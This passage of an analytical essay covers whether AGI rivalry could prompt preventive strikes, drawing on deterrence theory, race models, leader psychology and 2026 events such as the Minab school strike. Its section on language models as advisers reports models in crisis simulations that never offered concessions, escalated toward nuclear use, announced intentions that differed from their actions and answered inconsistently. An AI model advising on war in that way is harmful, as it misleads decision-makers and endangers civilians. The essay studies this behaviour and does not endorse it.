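### Fearon on nuclear weapons

Fearon does not think AGI will create a strong case for preventive war between nuclear powers. He argues this in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND and University of Pennsylvania volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

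He argues that a nuclear state is safe from conquest because it can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating the attacker's army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Thousands of extra American warheads do not change that, and neither would the economic growth that AGI might bring.

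AGI would undermine nuclear deterrence only if it made possible either a first strike that disarms the enemy or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, so Fearon does not see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds of success. A defence would have to stop smuggled bombs and underwater drones as well as missiles. The threatened state could also add decoys, isolate its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks, or hide weapons in the enemy's country in advance.

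If he is right, q is low between nuclear powers, at least when their survival is at stake. Nuclear weapons also raise the cost of striking. If a nuclear exchange would cost a state ten times the value of the prize, a 2% chance of one adds 0.2 to the cost of war. In the example above, this raises the cost from 0.15 to 0.35, and at that cost a state that can give way later never attacks.

Fearon's argument is about conquest and coercion, and he allows for other dangers. AGI could help a state take territory that is less vital, and he mentions that China might try to disable US forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Even a modest improvement in first-strike capability could set off an arms race and make crises more dangerous. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, so he does not address the part of the case for MAIM that rests on loss of control. Leaders may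 also act on their beliefs about AGI even if those beliefs are wrong.

### The CNAS study

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a study by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The press focused on its discussion of military strikes, which Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, summed up as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens."

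CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the US government hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Strikes on data centers are one option to examine, along with diplomacy, espionage and cyberattacks. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French technology site Developpez.com. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. At an event after the study came out, he said US agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

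Stokes assumes, without predicting it, that AGI exists or soon will, and asks what would follow. Several of his answers weaken the case for a preventive strike. AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

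He also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. This option makes waiting more attractive. If theft or imitation restores the balance half the time, even a certain breakthrough leaves q at 0.5, just below the threshold for attack. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller similarly argues that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if they expected China to put it to better use. They would then want to spy on US laboratories rather than destroy them.

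### Attacks on data centers in 2026

States at war had begun to hit data centers before Stokes's study appeared. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. Georgia Tech lists other cases from that war. On March 11, a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data center in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2. Ukraine attacked the Russian internet company Yandex that year.

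These attacks show that a state does not need exotic weapons to hit a commercial data center. They are much weaker evidence of what a state would lose by striking a rival's AGI development. Iran and Ukraine were already fighting wars, so each was only adding a target. A US strike on a Chinese data center, or a Chinese strike on a US one, could start a war, and the attacker would have to weigh its losses from the whole war against whatever delay it gained.

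The nuclear balance was different too. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and neither do the two Gulf states it hit. Ukraine attacked targets inside Russia, a nuclear power, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence that such an attack need not lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons either, and it had already been fighting Russia for years. None of these attacks was meant to stop an AGI project, so they are not evidence of how long a strike would delay one.

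Geography also separates the Gulf from the two leading AI powers. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that most American and Chinese data centers will be on home soil, which gives them some protection against all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. It also warns that an economy could come to depend on a few dozen very large sites. That would make a strike more tempting, since an attacker could do more damage with fewer missiles.

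### Restraint and resilience

Some analysts prefer to remove the reasons for a strike. One way is for both sides to slow down, but formal models of the AGI race show why this is hard to arrange. In the basic model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries simultaneously choose whether to keep a baseline pace or to accelerate and neglect risk, and exactly one of them develops AGI.

Suppose that, for each of two countries, getting AGI first is worth 10 and getting it second is worth 2. If AGI comes from an accelerated programme, its risks subtract 2 from each country's total. A country that accelerates alone always wins, and otherwise the odds are even. If neither accelerates, each expects 6. If one accelerates, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. If both accelerate, each expects 4. Whatever the other does, each country does better by accelerating, so both accelerate and end up worse off than if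 neither had.

If the risks instead subtract 5 from the payoff, a country that accelerates alone gets only 5, so neither has a reason to break an agreement to go slowly. Without an agreement they may still race, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues likewise find that when the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable but racing remains possible. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyzes a series of such games and also finds that accumulating risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

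The model by Abraham and colleagues explains why states race, but it does not cover whether they would strike, because the countries in it cannot attack each other. Still, an agreement to develop AI slowly would reduce the fear of a sudden shift in power, which would make striking first less valuable.

Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that states could enforce such an agreement by setting safety and security standards and responding to violations in steps, starting with measures such as cutting off exports of advanced chips. A coalition would threaten force only in extreme cases. He distinguishes this from a preemptive strike because the target would have broken a rule it knew about.

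Another approach is to make strikes less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the US AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the calculation, resilience shortens the delay that a strike causes. If fighting takes 0.15 from the attacker's utility, a strike that sets the rival back for only half of the future is no longer worthwhile.

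Mueller's earlier essay for Kreps and colleagues points out the limits of this approach. Defences cost money in advance and can slow down the AI work they protect, and an attacker can still target whatever weak point remains. Making attacks less likely to succeed also deters only if attacking is expensive, because a state may as well try a cyberattack that costs almost nothing, even when the odds are poor. Threats of retaliation could give an attacker more to lose, but they are less believable against small attacks whose source is hard to identify.

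Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which works only if each side can damage the other's projects. Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might want the United States to build its data centers in remote places and not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor the projects and sabotage them without killing many people. Frelinger and Mueller instead want the United States to harden its data centers, but a rival that sees this happening may decide to attack before the work is finished.

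## Where leaders and their advisers depart from the calculation

The calculations about striking a rival's AI assume a leader who chooses consistently, decides alone and has a fair idea of the odds. Often none of these assumptions holds, and Bueno de Mesquita later changed his account of what leaders want. Governments have also begun to use AI systems in military planning, which introduces other errors.

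### Gambling to avoid a loss

Suppose a leader must choose between losing 30 for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of losing 100. The gamble loses 40 on average, so a risk-neutral leader would accept the sure loss, but many people would gamble. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky based prospect theory, published in 1979, on choices like this. In one experiment, 92% of people preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. When the same amounts were gains, 80% took the sure 3,000. *Prospect Theory in International Relations* notes that most people chose the option with the lower expected value both times.

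In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now or feel entitled to. Each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. If pain grows with the square root of the loss, a sure loss of 30 causes 5.5 units of pain, while a 40% chance of losing 100 causes only 0.4 × 10 = 4. To avoid the sure loss, a leader who judges losses this way would accept up to a 55% chance of losing 100, whereas a risk-neutral leader would accept at most 30%. The first leader may therefore order a risky strike if he sees a rival's AI lead as a loss of 30.

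The 1985 revision could label this leader risk-acceptant and predict his choice correctly, but it cannot explain a leader whose attitude to risk changes with how the choice is described. If he starts with 100, the same choice can be described as one between keeping 70 for certain and a 60% chance of keeping everything. If he values these outcomes as gains from zero, again by their square roots, the sure 70 is worth 8.4 and the gamble 6, so he now chooses the sure 70. The final outcomes are identical under both descriptions, so no utility function over final outcomes can produce both choices.

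A defender of expected utility can answer that leaders rarely have the sure option that the experiments offer. Waiting while a rival builds AI, for example, is also a gamble. Analysts also seldom know a leader's reference point in advance, and if they infer it from the leader's decision, prospect theory can explain any decision.

Still, the theory gives a reason to watch what each government regards as normal. A government that considers AI leadership its right may take greater risks to keep it than a government used to second place would take to gain it. Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that the risk is higher for a state defending an AGI monopoly is consistent with this, although they reached it through different reasoning.

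### Whose interests count

A government's preferences can be inconsistent even if each member's are consistent. Suppose three equally strong factions are considering how to respond to a rival's AI programme. From best to worst, one ranks the options as strike, sabotage, waiting; another as sabotage, waiting, strike; and the third as waiting, strike, sabotage. Majorities then prefer a strike to sabotage, sabotage to waiting, and waiting to a strike, so the decision depends on who sets the agenda. *The War Trap* avoided this problem by assuming one strong leader.

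Much of the power over AI also lies outside government. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes how Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed in late 2024 to supply models to US government agencies through defence-industry partners. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. These closer ties make it somewhat more reasonable to treat the United States as one actor. But a president who promises a rival that American AI development will slow down still needs private companies to comply, so the rival has to judge the companies' intentions as well as the president's.

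Bueno de Mesquita himself later changed the goal he assigned to leaders. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), he, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow argued that leaders try to stay in office, whether or not that serves the national interest. A leader stays in power by satisfying a winning coalition, the group of supporters whose backing he needs. He draws them from the selectorate, which is everyone with a say in choosing the leader.

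How a leader spends depends on the size of his coalition, the group of supporters he needs to stay in power. Suppose he has 100 to spend, and can either divide it among them or buy a public good worth 2 to every citizen. With 10 supporters, each would get 10 from dividing the money, so they prefer that. With 1,000, each would get only 0.1, so they prefer the public good. Victory in war is largely a public good, so leaders with large coalitions, as in democracies, should avoid wars they might lose and try hard to win the ones they fight. A dictator can lose a war and stay in power if he keeps paying a few generals.

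The same logic can make a war rational for a leader and bad for his country. Suppose he has a 20% chance of keeping office if he does nothing. If he goes to war, he has a 40% chance of winning and so staying in office. Fighting doubles his chance of keeping power, even if the country can expect to lose heavily. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* cites research on politicians who take such gambles to rescue their careers. A commenter on the essay adds that even a defeat can help a dictator if it rallies people behind him.

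Walt distinguishes "thin" rationality, where people pursue whatever goals they have, from "thick" rationality, where the theorist also specifies the goals. The 2003 theory is thick, which makes it easier to test because researchers can estimate the size of a coalition before a war. If analysts choose the goal afterward, they can make any war look rational.

For a decision about AI, the strike-or-wait calculation may then be wrong to count national gains and losses. A leader would care about a rival's breakthrough to the extent that it threatened his own position. If he depended on voters, he might prefer secret sabotage to a missile strike. The strike would do more damage but could fail in public, while voters might never hear about failed sabotage.

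### Overconfidence and hype

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that wars often begin when an attacker believes it has found a way to win quickly, frequently through new technology. Germany's leaders, encouraged by their country's railways and industry, expected a rapid victory over France in 1914. After beating France in 1940, Hitler expected the Soviet Union to fall so fast that he sent his troops in without winter coats. The United States overrated helicopters and bombing in Vietnam and precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. Vladimir Putin may have expected invading Ukraine in 2022 to be almost as easy as seizing Crimea in 2014.

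These cases all went badly, and Brookings acknowledges that quick victories happen. There is also a selection effect. Suppose the true chance of winning is 0.4, and half of all leaders estimate it at 0.6 and half at 0.2. If only the optimists attack, every attacker is overconfident even though the average estimate is right.

Bueno de Mesquita's theory can allow for mistaken leaders, because it requires only that they act on their own estimates. But when those estimates are wrong, public data predict leaders' decisions less well, especially if many of them are nearly indifferent between going to war and not.

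AI makes large errors likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a common cycle in which people first expect too much of a technology, during a "hype period", and may later trust it too little even though it has improved. The essay is about nuclear systems, but the cycle also matters for preventive attacks. Two errors during a hype period favour a strike. A state may overrate its own AI-enabled forces, which raises its estimate of its chance of winning now, and it may overrate its rival's programme, which makes it more afraid of the rival's future strength.

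In the strike-or-wait example, q was the probability that a rival's breakthrough would shift power, and the state attacked if q was above 0.54. Suppose q is really 0.4. Waiting is then worth 0.38 and striking 0.35, so the state should wait. If its intelligence service reports 0.6, waiting appears to be worth only 0.34, and the state attacks by mistake. A state that undervalues a technology makes the opposite mistake and waits when its own interests favour a strike.

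The essay also gives reasons for optimism. Militaries test their systems strictly, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. States confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have less reason to take risks with AI.

### Language models as advisers

Erskine and Miller expect AI systems to contribute more and more directly to decisions on whether to go to war, mostly by giving predictions and recommendations to the people who decide. How such a system weighs victory against losses would then also affect those decisions.

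Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, measured these weights in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. He wrote five scenarios resembling recent conflicts and varied seven factors in each, such as whether expected casualties were high or low. Using every combination of factors gave 640 versions. He ran each version 100 times, asking the model to rate from 0 to 100 whether it would order an invasion.

| Change in the scenario | Average effect on the invasion score |
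|---|---|
| High domestic support | +25.6 |
| High probability of victory | +22.9 |
| Closing window of opportunity | +1.1 |
| High civilian casualties | −5.7 |
| Severe economic shock | −6.5 |
| High military casualties | −7.6 |
| Universal international condemnation | −8.9 |

The large effect of domestic support fits the political survival theory better than the 1981 formula, which has no term for voters. The closing window, the factor closest to a motive for preventive attack, hardly mattered. But the ranking of the factors depends on the levels Chupilkin chose for them. High military casualties meant at least 10,000 deaths, compared with at most 1,000 for low casualties, and a threat of half a million deaths might have outweighed every other factor.

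He called the results "remarkably consistent" across models, which seems too generous. In the one scenario he gave to five models, a high probability of victory lowered Claude Sonnet 3.5's score by 7.7 points, and a closing window raised it by 19.3. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

Two experiments from 2026 used newer models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. On each turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

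No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. A settlement often requires one side to give something up, so an adviser that never recommended concessions could miss deals that both sides would prefer to war.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. This resembles a leader gambling to avoid a loss, but an expected utility maximizer might do the same if defeat at the deadline is final, because a losing player then has little left to protect. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the effect of the story.

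In every game about a shift in power, the models argued for acting before the balance changed. But the prompts encouraged this, and Claude cited the scenario's warning that the opportunity might not come again.

The models misjudged each other too. GPT-5.2 tended to predict milder actions than its opponents took. In one deadline game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real strike but still predicted only another threat.

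Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers.

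This is consistent with Payne's finding that each of his models used tactical nuclear weapons in at least 64% of its games. Payne counted whole games, in which two players could escalate over many turns and one had to win, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers.

The models were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of crisis questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An expected utility maximizer should change its answer only if it is indifferent between the options. Some of these choices may have been close, and the researchers used a setting that allows randomness in the output. But a leader who asked only once would not know that the model might recommend something different the next time.

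The answers also changed with the country. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy. They had no human answers for comparison, and developers have since released stronger models, so neither experiment shows whether today's AI would give a leader worse advice than his staff would.

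### Better forecasts and war

AI could also help by forecasting who would win. In the earlier example of private information, A put its chance of victory at 0.8, B put its own at 0.6, and no division of the territory satisfied both. If both accepted a forecast that gave A a 0.7 chance, any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8 would satisfy both.

*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* cites Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke's finding that states with reconnaissance satellites are less likely to be involved in high-casualty disputes. The essay treats this as weak evidence that better information reduces war. But it argues that AI forecasts are unlikely to have the same effect, because states gain from keeping rivals uncertain and may create new secrets as old ones become visible. Each government might also trust only its own forecasting system.

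In that case the two sides could keep disagreeing, with more confidence than before. Erskine and Miller warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer produces. They think fluent language models make this bias worse because the models only imitate judgment and a concern for truth, but users believe they have both.

Even a perfect forecast that both sides trusted would not solve a commitment problem. In the strike-or-wait example, a state that puts q at 0.5 waits if it has no forecast. If it knew from a perfect forecast whether power would shift, it would attack in the half of cases where it would. A state that puts q at 0.6 always attacks without the forecast, but with it would attack in only 60% of cases. Better forecasts therefore prevent some preventive wars and cause others.

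### Maven and the Minab school

The 2026 war with Iran showed how AI can make force easier to use. The US military planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Accounts differ on the role of Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

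Faster planning can lead leaders to underestimate the cost of a war. Suppose a state puts q at 0.6 and a war would cost it 0.25. Striking is worth 0.25 and waiting 0.28, so it should wait. If its leader believes, because of fast targeting, that the cost is only 0.15, striking appears to be worth 0.35 and waiting 0.34, so he attacks. This is an inference from the model, since the reporting on Maven covers how the United States chose targets and doesn't address why it went to war.

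On February 28, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry pointed to American responsibility. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed, and a UN mission reported 157 deaths in all, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

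The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the base, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, citing an Associated Press analysis. An American analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

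The role of AI remains disputed. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled and reviewed the target list, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Both accounts could be true, since software can recommend a school that people have left listed as a military building in a database. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but they were still unpublished in late October.

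If the reports about the 2019 note are right, someone in the government knew about the school but the officers planning the strike did not. The error is then also a problem for the assumption of a single decision-maker.

Faster targeting multiplies the errors that remain in the data. If one target in 500 is wrong, a military that hits 50 targets a day makes a mistake every ten days, and one that hits 1,000 makes two a day. Reviewers also have less time for each target unless more are added. AI could help them by comparing satellite images or searching public records, and Albergotti argues that either might have revealed the school.

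In at least one earlier case, there is no evidence that AI made strikes safer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven was introduced there. The timing alone does not show that the software caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed.

An attack on a rival's AI programme would depend on the same kind of records. If those records were out of date, missiles could destroy the wrong buildings and leave the important chips intact, so the attacker would lose more and gain a shorter delay than its leader expected.
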